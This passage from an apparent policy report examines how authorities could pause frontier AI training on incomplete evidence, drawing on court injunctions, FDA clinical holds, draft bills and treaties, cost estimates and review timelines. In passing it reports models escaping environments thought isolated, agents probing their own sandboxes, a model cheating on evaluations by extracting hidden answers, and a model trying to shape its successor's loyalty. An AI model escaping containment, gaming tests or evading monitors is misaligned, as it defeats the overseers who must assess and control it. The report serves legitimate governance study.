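Under a similar rule for AI, an authority that paused a training run and then did no testing would lose its right to the pause. The weakness is that what counts as "reasonable" depends on the case, so the measure has no fixed end date. Japan kept its rule until another government sued and won.

In US courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for the same length of time for good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and can last until the end of the case. A party seeking one must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance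 of hardship favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted limits on the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises, to protect whales. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, and that a lower court had been too lenient in accepting a "possibility" of it. Showing only that harm cannot be ruled out would presumably fail as well. If the balance of hardship tips sharply in a party's favor, some appeals courts let it show only "serious questions" about whether it would win, but it must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

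Courts generally apply much the same four-part test to a restraining order as to an injunction. Because a restraining order is short, they can issue it without first hearing the other side, but they still require nearly as strong evidence. This counts somewhat against the idea that a shorter stop needs less evidence.

EU competition law requires less proof of wrongdoing. The European Commission can order interim measures when it finds, at first sight, that a company has broken the rules and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The order must run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. The Commission rarely uses this power. In October 2019 it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop enforcing certain exclusivity terms, its first such order in 18 years. That order came nearly four months after the Commission formally set out its objections,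 whereas OpenAI's entire September pause lasted about six days.

### Powers written for AI

The US government had no power designed for halting an AI model when it acted against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objects that officials improvised with legal tools designed for other things and gave the company no due process, which was a serious problem even if the decision was right.

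A bill now before Congress would create almost exactly the kind of two-stage halt this report covers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

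A provisional order would need only a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment, and would last at most 45 days. For a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding with reasons. Before a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, and can skip this only by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait. The order must also state the criteria for lifting it.

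The bar for starting a pause is low because only the risk, not the harm, must be "imminent", meaning present or impending. A half-trained model that could soon become dangerous would seem to qualify. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, where the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary appoints the hearing officer. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so an order that lapsed might never come before a judge.

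Bullock found that an earlier draft of the bill left unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The bill would now require licensed auditors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could still decline to issue an order, whether because of doubts about the danger or for political reasons. The bill would also close the June route by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on this ground.

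A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would cover AI systems that "could cause" catastrophic harm and require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

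Under the EU AI Act, which is already in force, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the Act does not expressly require an evaluation first. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

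These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, were mainly meant to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems and included no changes to these steps. The Act is still a weak basis for a provisional pause. The alert requires only suspicion, but it starts an inquiry, not a pause, and the power to restrict or withdraw applies to a model's availability on the market. A company could keep training the next version while the Commission studied the last one.

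### Who could order a pause across borders

Internationally, the order could come from a technical secretariat, a council of governments, or each state on its own territory. A secretariat has the expertise and can act within hours, but it cannot enforce an order itself. A council has political weight, but its members can block an order. States can enforce an order against their own companies but have strong incentives to be lenient with them.

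The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, combines all three. Its technical body could order a pause in a training run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause would last until the body thought it safe to continue. The draft sets no numerical trigger or time limit. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sits above the technical body. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

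A pause would begin without a vote and stand unless a member objected. This is quick, but the United States could veto a pause on an American training run, and China could veto one on a Chinese run. The drafters accept the veto because it reflects where power lies. They model their surprise inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote against them, but their draft requires the Council to approve each inspection unanimously. Applying the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule to pauses would make it much harder for one country to protect its own laboratory.

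The pause power would mostly cover smaller work, because the treaty would already ban ordinary training above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than several well-known models of 2025 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. A state that discovered a run above the limits on its territory would have to halt it, report it and wait for the technical body's permission to resume.

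The draft's closest equivalent to a two-stage halt applies to changes in the rules. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could tighten the computing limits immediately, without prior approval. The change would last 30 days and then need the Council's approval. The draft could have set the same 30-day deadline for pauses of individual runs, and it is hard to see why it did not.

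A state with "credible evidence" that someone was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty could also act alone against another country. As a last resort, it could sabotage or even bomb the facilities, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Since the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. This is the most dangerous form of provisional action on incomplete evidence, because an air strike, unlike a pause, can't be reversed after review.

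### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

Companies could in principle skip this process and agree among themselves to pause, but in the United States that could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the justification. As Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing products.

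The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that pauses by itself runs little risk because it has agreed to nothing. A contract between laboratories carries the most risk. Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor falls in between, because each company signs only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another's work. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

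Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that followed a failed test, since the people at risk are mostly not customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy. New federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors would help a little.

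A statute would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that stops training when the law requires it has not conspired with anyone. The voluntary accord of September 2026 gives no obvious protection of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would protect a company that received an order, but each order binds one developer and its affiliates. Rivals with similar models could keep training until the Secretary made a separate determination about them, and the company under the order could not lawfully bargain with them to stop.

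## What stops during the pause: full and partial restrictions

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary either suspend a model's development or restrict it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly chose to restrict, stopping the work that worried them and letting the rest continue. A *partial restriction* stops only some activities on a flagged run. It disrupts less work than a full stop, so it is easier to justify on weak evidence, but it leaves some of the danger in place.

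### From extra monitoring to a complete stop

The options below run from lightest to heaviest, judged by how much work stops.

| Restriction | Danger it addresses | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Misbehaviour that nobody would otherwise notice | Damage done before anyone reacts; a model that hides what it is doing |
| No internet or tool access | Attacks on outside systems | The model keeps learning; thieves can still take it |
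| No training beyond the current saved copy | Further growth in this model's abilities | Anything the model can already do |
| Smaller runs only | A sudden large jump in ability | Lessons from small runs that make the next large one stronger |
| RL stopped, evaluations allowed | A model learning to cheat or attack for reward | Accidents during evaluations |
| All work on the model stopped | Nearly anything the model could do while running | Theft of the saved copy; similar models; no new evidence for the review |
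| All the developer's frontier training stopped | The same fault in the developer's other new models | Finished models already in use; research on methods; rival developers |

Stopping more work does not always make a pause safer. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so a pause that stopped RL but let evaluations continue could have left the riskier activity running. Cutting internet access protects outsiders only if the isolation holds, and in both July and September OpenAI's models got out of environments the company thought were isolated.

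A complete stop on one model would prevent anyone from running it to check whether the early evidence was right. It therefore needs an exception for the reviewers, who would run the model in the most isolated environment available.

Under any of these restrictions, researchers can still look for better training methods, and under most of them they can use older models to generate training data. This matters little over two weeks, but over six months it could make the restarted run much stronger than the one that stopped.

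### Why a run can stop and restart

Training is a long series of small adjustments to a model's weights. The training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, which holds the weights, a record of recent adjustments used to size the next ones, and the run's place in the training data. Loading the checkpoint lets the run continue almost as if it had never stopped.

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware often fails. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. A deliberate pause loses no more than one of those interruptions did, which is the work since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. Pausing RL is a little more complicated because the model may be halfway through thousands of tasks, but the developer can start those tasks again. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large RL run it had paused, but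 kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

The saved checkpoint that lets a developer resume training after a pause with little lost work can also be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies it can run it and, with enough chips, continue training it elsewhere. A pause order should therefore also cover saved copies, by limiting who can open them and recording every use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades possible controls by how ready the technology is. It rates security for model weights as medium, meaning that it still needs significant work. It gives a low rating to models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy much less useful.

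### Sending every chip to customers

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposes controlling a developer's chips rather than its models. During a temporary pause, the developer could use its computing power only for external inference, which means running existing models for customers, and would have to leave any spare chips idle. It therefore could not do frontier training. The group thinks the US government could impose this with almost no preparation, and regards it as a stopgap until better rules let training resume.

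The inference has to be for outsiders because the model's attempts at tasks during RL are also inference, so a rule that simply required inference would allow much of an RL run to go ahead.

The group names two main weaknesses. Companies might generate training data and store it for later, and human researchers would keep making inference more efficient, so the same chips could do more when training resumed. A customer could also use the model to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. To prevent this, the group would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors with roughly an employee's access would check how the computing power was used, and if penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might suffice.

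A bigger problem for a two-stage halt is that the rule leaves no computing power for the review. The group would like to reserve some for safety research during a pause, but says regulators would struggle to distinguish that research from work that makes models more capable. Its longer-term scheme addresses this by requiring publication. Developers would spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, and they would have to publish the results of that research and most of its code. A company would have little reason to hide capability research in the safety share, because its rivals could use the results too. A review could have a small allowance of computing power on similar terms, although auditors would have to see the results of cyberattack tests privately.

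The rule also does nothing about a dangerous model that customers are already using, and might lead the developer to run more copies of it. The group acknowledges that slowing down in general has a related limit, since a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to that model should above all take it out of use. Another of the group's proposals deals with this more directly by letting models help with AI research only if they finished training, for example, at least nine months earlier.

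### What a paused day costs

The cost of a pause depends on the size of the cluster, the price of its chips, and what the chips do in the meantime. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, measures data centres in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The largest AI data centre had 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend has held for the eighteen months since June 2025, the largest should now have about 1.7 million.

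Renting an H100 cost between $1.38 and $11.68 an hour in March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). The top price can't apply to a whole cluster, since 1.7 million chips would then cost $477 million a day. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, including serving customers, which is $137 million a day. The calculations below therefore use the $1.38 price.

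A pause can cost a developer money in three ways:

- **Idle hardware.** OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it would presumably keep paying while they did nothing.
- **Redeployed hardware.** If the developer moves the chips to paying customers, it loses only the rent that those customers don't cover.
- **Delay.** The next model starts earning later. Developers don't publish what a new model adds to their income, so the table assumes $2 billion a year in the low case and $20 billion in the high case.

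| Cost per day | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Idle hardware | 300,000 chips × 24 hours × $1.38 = $10 million | 1.7 million chips × 24 hours × $1.38 = $56 million |
| Hardware offered to customers | Nothing, if customers cover all the rent | $28 million, if they cover half |
| Delay to the next model | $2 billion ÷ 365 = $5 million | $20 billion ÷ 365 = $55 million |
| Total with idle hardware | $15 million | $111 million |
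| Total with redeployed hardware | $5 million | $83 million |

A two-week pause would then cost between about $75 million and $1.6 billion. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the companies knows the value of an earlier release. In the high case, moving half the chips to customers saves only a quarter of the total, because it does not shorten the delay. The delay may be shorter than the pause if staff use the time for work they would have had to do anyway. During OpenAI's August pause, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

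Lighter restrictions are much cheaper. If half the computing in the high case were inference, monitoring all of it at OpenAI's estimated 20% overhead would cost about $6 million a day, roughly a tenth of the cost of idle hardware. Testing is cheap too. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, about the cost of leaving the smaller cluster idle for a day. A developer should therefore spend freely on tests that would end a pause even a day sooner.

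A national pause would also reduce the US lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at about four to eight months in raw capabilities. A two-week pause would use up at most 6% to 12% of that lead, and probably less, since Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models.

### Clinical holds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly stops medical research on incomplete evidence, and its system for deciding how much to stop is the closest developed precedent for AI training pauses. A company must file an application before testing a new drug on people. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already in progress. *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), an FDA manual for drug reviewers, distinguishes full holds, which cover every trial under the application, from partial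 holds, which cover only some trials or part of one.

When the FDA puts an ongoing trial on hold, the company can't give the drug to new patients. It must also take existing patients off the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for holding a phase 1 trial, usually a drug's first test in people:

- Patients face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
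- The researchers running the trial aren't qualified.
- The brochure that describes the drug to them is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women who could have children because of possible harm to fertility or to a future child.

In later phases, the FDA can also hold a trial whose design clearly can't meet its objectives. Missing information alone is enough for a hold, which is close to the "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI applied to Astra.

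A hold then proceeds as follows.

1. FDA staff discuss the problem with the company and try to settle it, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.
2. The director of the responsible division decides whether to impose a hold, and can't delegate the decision to anyone more junior. The order can go out by telephone.
3. Within 30 days the FDA sends written reasons and the steps the company must take.
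4. The company replies when it is ready. If the reply leaves out any of the issues, the FDA tells the company within 14 days, and the FDA's own deadline doesn't start to run.
5. Once it has a complete reply, the FDA has 30 days to lift, keep or change the hold, with reasons. It can turn a full hold into a partial one.

These deadlines limit how long the FDA can take over each step, but not how long the hold can last. The company may not restart until the FDA allows it, even if the agency misses its 30-day deadline, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. After a year on hold, the FDA can move the application to inactive status, and after five inactive years it can terminate it. Termination is the closest equivalent to a confirmed halt. Before terminating, the FDA normally has to propose it, give the company 30 days to respond and offer a hearing. If it finds an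 immediate and substantial danger to health, it can terminate at once and offer the hearing afterwards.

In October 2016 the FDA imposed a partial hold that worked almost exactly like a two-stage halt. The agency stopped AstraZeneca from enrolling new patients in head and neck cancer trials after preliminary findings about bleeding, and lifted the hold after reviewing the company's full analysis of the bleeding, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

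In October 2023 the FDA halted enrolment in trials of the lymphoma drug lacutamab after a patient died, but let patients who were benefiting stay on the drug if they consented again. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2024, after it and the company concluded that the drug had not caused the death, according to Awesome Capital's *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), a repost of an article from the medical news site Medscape. The FDA also put all studies of magrolimab in two blood cancers on hold after trial data showed a higher risk of death. Its maker, Gilead, stopped developing it for blood cancers.

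A hold can also extend to a related product. BioWorld reports that in January 2026 the FDA placed holds on two of Regenxbio's gene therapies after a preliminary analysis of a single tumour, in a patient who had received only one of them. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide whether to extend a pause to models that share training methods with a flagged one.

Even a partial hold can last a long time. The FDA put one on lovo-cel, bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease, in December 2021 and lifted it a year later, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*.

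Most of the evidence on how long holds last comes from holds that companies made public, since the FDA doesn't have to announce them. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) found 39 public holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. Holds for toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, and holds for manufacturing problems took 108. Small and medium-sized companies lost a median of 15% of their market value after a toxicity hold, while large ones lost nothing. A study of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies found that the FDA had lifted about 80% by the end of the study. These holds lasted an average of 6.2 months, though some lasted more than 19. The FDA had required a change to the trial in at least half of the lifted cases.

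Figures that include unannounced holds are less encouraging. The drug centre received 1,410 new applications in fiscal 2013 and put 125 of them on hold within 30 days of receiving them. Somewhat more than half of those 125 became active within a year.

Provisional stops usually last months, even in a well-run system with staff, deadlines and written reasons. Some of that time is specific to medicine, where a company may need to run new animal studies or redesign a trial. Still, these delays are a reason not to expect an imposed AI pause to end in two weeks, as OpenAI's did.

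Unlike a hold on a drug trial, a hold on AI training has to secure the product as well as stop the training. A drug can't do much harm while it sits in a warehouse, but a stolen checkpoint can be running on someone else's computers within hours.

### Matching the restriction to the evidence

A reasonable rule is to stop the activity that the evidence points to, and to stop more only if the evidence also casts doubt on the lighter restriction. In practice:

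- If tests suggest a dangerous ability but the model has not misbehaved, stop training it further, cut its access to the internet and keep testing it.
- If it has learned to cheat in certain RL environments, remove those environments and go back to an earlier checkpoint.
- If it has evaded its monitors or escaped its isolation, stop everything except the reviewers' tests, because the lighter restrictions rely on monitoring and isolation.
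- If the fault is in something that several runs share, such as the software that isolates them, stop all of those runs.
- If someone may have stolen the weights, securing the remaining copies matters more than stopping the training.

In the first hours, nobody may know which of these applies. It is safer to stop broadly and then release work piece by piece, and a day of broad stoppage causes little disruption compared with a long halt. OpenAI did roughly this after the Hugging Face break-in, and the FDA does it when it changes a full hold to a partial one.

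The rule works much less well between rival states, because partial restrictions are harder to check. Outsiders can detect an idle data centre because it uses little power and gives off little heat, but a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI rate controls on a whole data centre, such as switches that shut off its chips, as technically ready. They give low ratings to monitoring through software or features built into the chips, and warn that software monitoring may be easier to subvert.

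*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would rely partly on chip features such as offline licensing. A chip with this feature would need a new licence from time to time to keep working, so a regulator could stop a cluster by withholding the next one. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that not all the hardware changes in their plan are ready to use.

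The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion about its own proposal. It thinks American auditors could enforce the customers-only rule at home, but that an international pause without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Shutting down most chips is the heaviest restriction, and governments would want strong evidence before accepting it. The group suggests modifying chips in advance instead, so that they can run models but not train them, though Barnett and colleagues think this would still take significant work.

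## The review: what is tested and how long it takes

A provisional pause needs to last about as long as it takes to gather better evidence, and that time varies greatly with the danger. OpenAI needed only a few days of tests to reach its first conclusion about Astra's hacking ability. Finding out whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology took much longer. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in February 2026, when the models they had tested were more than half a year old.

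### The stages of an assessment

Reviewers first need access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets them train it further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the model's internal calculations. At every level, testers also want a version without refusal training, because a model that declines to write an attack may still be able to write one.

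Deeper access to the model can save time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer about 1% of the time. Testers who can only ask it questions would need about 1,500 answers to measure that rate to within half a percentage point, but they may need far fewer if they can read the model's probabilities directly. Deeper access also makes leaks more damaging, so the company has to set up protections first, which takes staff time. A developer could settle the terms of access before any alarm, and a rule on provisional pauses should require it, so that the review isn't delayed while lawyers negotiate a confidentiality agreement.

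Testers don't have to negotiate access to a model when its weights are public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, about six weeks after the newest of them was released.

Automated benchmarks, sets of tasks that software runs and marks, are the fastest part of the review. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Even a crude test can detect a jump that large. Benchmarks are a weaker guide to what a model could do against an alert defender. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated networks that did not yet include active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5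 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call *elicitation*. They improve the instructions, add tools, allow more attempts and look into why the model failed. A short deadline harms this stage most. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or even rerun those that broke. They can find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate the model's ability, so the most likely mistake is missing something.

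In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model to attack realistic targets, which for Astra were a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI reports that the model found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page, and that it found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. These results are much closer to the Critical definition than any benchmark score.

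Red-teaming has no fixed endpoint, so its results depend on how much effort the testers put in. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which paid attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to break through safeguards, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

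Human trials measure whether people do better with the model than without it. In the quick kind, participants only write plans. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that accompanied its release, describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had Opus 4 and others had only the internet. The plans written with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high.

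Slow tests happen in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues asked novices to do tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only four or five people in each group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. A review that depended on such a trial might take months and still not get a clear answer.

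Analysis can be as hard as testing. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not at OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

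An independent group should then check the reasoning, because the check can change the answer. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the models. METR reviewed the next report, from August, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months after mid-July.

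The last stage, a written decision with reasons, can take as little as a day, as it did for OpenAI's first finding on Astra.

### How long whole assessments have taken

| Assessment | Length of the work | When outsiders learned the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first tests of Astra's hacking ability | A few days | The next day |
| Outside tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | A week or less | When Anthropic released the models |
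| METR and Redwood Research, review of OpenAI's internal monitoring | Three weeks | About three months after the latest date their review covered |
| OpenAI's fuller assessment of Astra | 25 days | As soon as it ended |
| METR, assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | One week after it ended |
| Hong and colleagues, biology trial | About two months in the laboratory | About six months after the laboratory work |

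The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Companies have often allowed much less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with its o3 model, after giving testers six months with GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

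More time does not always produce a clear result. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

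### Why reviews may get slower

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. They also warn in the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Longer tasks take more work to calibrate. METR scores a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so somebody has to do the task or estimate the time. Having three skilled people each attempt 50 tasks of 27 hours would take 4,050 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. Testers can do this in advance, but they would have to keep adding tasks because models soon become too capable for the existing ones.

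Work that has no checkable answer is also harder to grade. For the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are reassuring about what the models can do, but they make it less likely that AI will soon speed up reviews by writing the tests. AI can already help where success is easy to verify, as it did in September when OpenAI's agents searched for ways out of their own sandboxes.

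A review period that is long enough in 2026 may be too short by 2028. A law could handle this by setting the number of days in a schedule that a technical agency can update, up to a maximum that only the legislature can change.

### The fight over 30 and 90 days

In May and June 2026, the United States publicly debated how long reviews should take, although the debate concerned finished models awaiting release, not training runs. A draft executive order would have let the government study new frontier models for 90 days before their public release, if the developer agreed. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who had seen the draft and said it was meant to make testing more robust. The official said that in earlier rounds the companies had done "a lot of hand holding" and had largely explained their own models, but that government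 agencies now felt ready to test the models themselves.

President Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, because he feared the order would weaken the US lead over China. Some industry officials had pushed to cut the period to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. O'Brien suggests in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry.

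The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", a small group it selects with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Taking part is voluntary. Tech Policy Press notes that both the May draft and the final order rule out mandatory licensing, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI".

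Critics also objected to the NSA director's discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a "dangerous precedent" that the government could use against companies it was in dispute with. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

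Outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is enough for the government's own tests. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the coverage threshold. The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

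A 30-day review has about 21 working days, which just covers the European minimum of 20 if testers get access on the first day. A 14-day review has 10, half the minimum. A 90-day review has about 64, enough for a study as long as METR's at Anthropic. The main difference, on this rough comparison, is that 30 days allows time to run existing tests properly, while 90 days also allows time to build new ones.

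The case for 90 days is weaker for a halted training run than for a finished model, because the hardware may also sit idle. However, a pause helps testers by keeping the model unchanged while they examine it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change during a long pre-release evaluation, so that the company releases a different version from the one tested.

### Setting a deadline

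If the deadline comes before the slowest necessary test can finish, the reviewers have to decide without its result, but a much later deadline makes every false alarm cost more. Fully stopping a run costs between $15 million and $111 million a day, so a 30-day pause costs roughly $450 million to $3.3 billion, and a 90-day pause three times as much.

No single review length suits every danger. OpenAI confirmed Astra's hacking ability in 25 days, partly because a working attack on a browser is conclusive evidence. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing research automation, and the result was still uncertain. A laboratory trial in biology would take longer than any deadline in the American debate.

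A better design has one outer limit and several decision points before it. The schedule below uses days 7, 30 and 90.

| Day | Evidence that could exist | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The original test repeated on fresh tasks; a search of the records for cheating or a faulty setup; first impressions from experts | Lifting the pause if the alarm came from a broken test; otherwise narrowing or widening the restriction |
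| 30 | Full benchmarks with proper elicitation; expert attacks on realistic targets; a first outside evaluation; short trials on paper | A final decision on most cyber findings; conditions for a restart where the evidence is still mixed |
| 90 | New tests built for this model; an independent check of the analysis; the practical part of a laboratory trial, if the organisers had recruited people and approved the methods beforehand | A final decision on everything else, with the remaining uncertainty stated |

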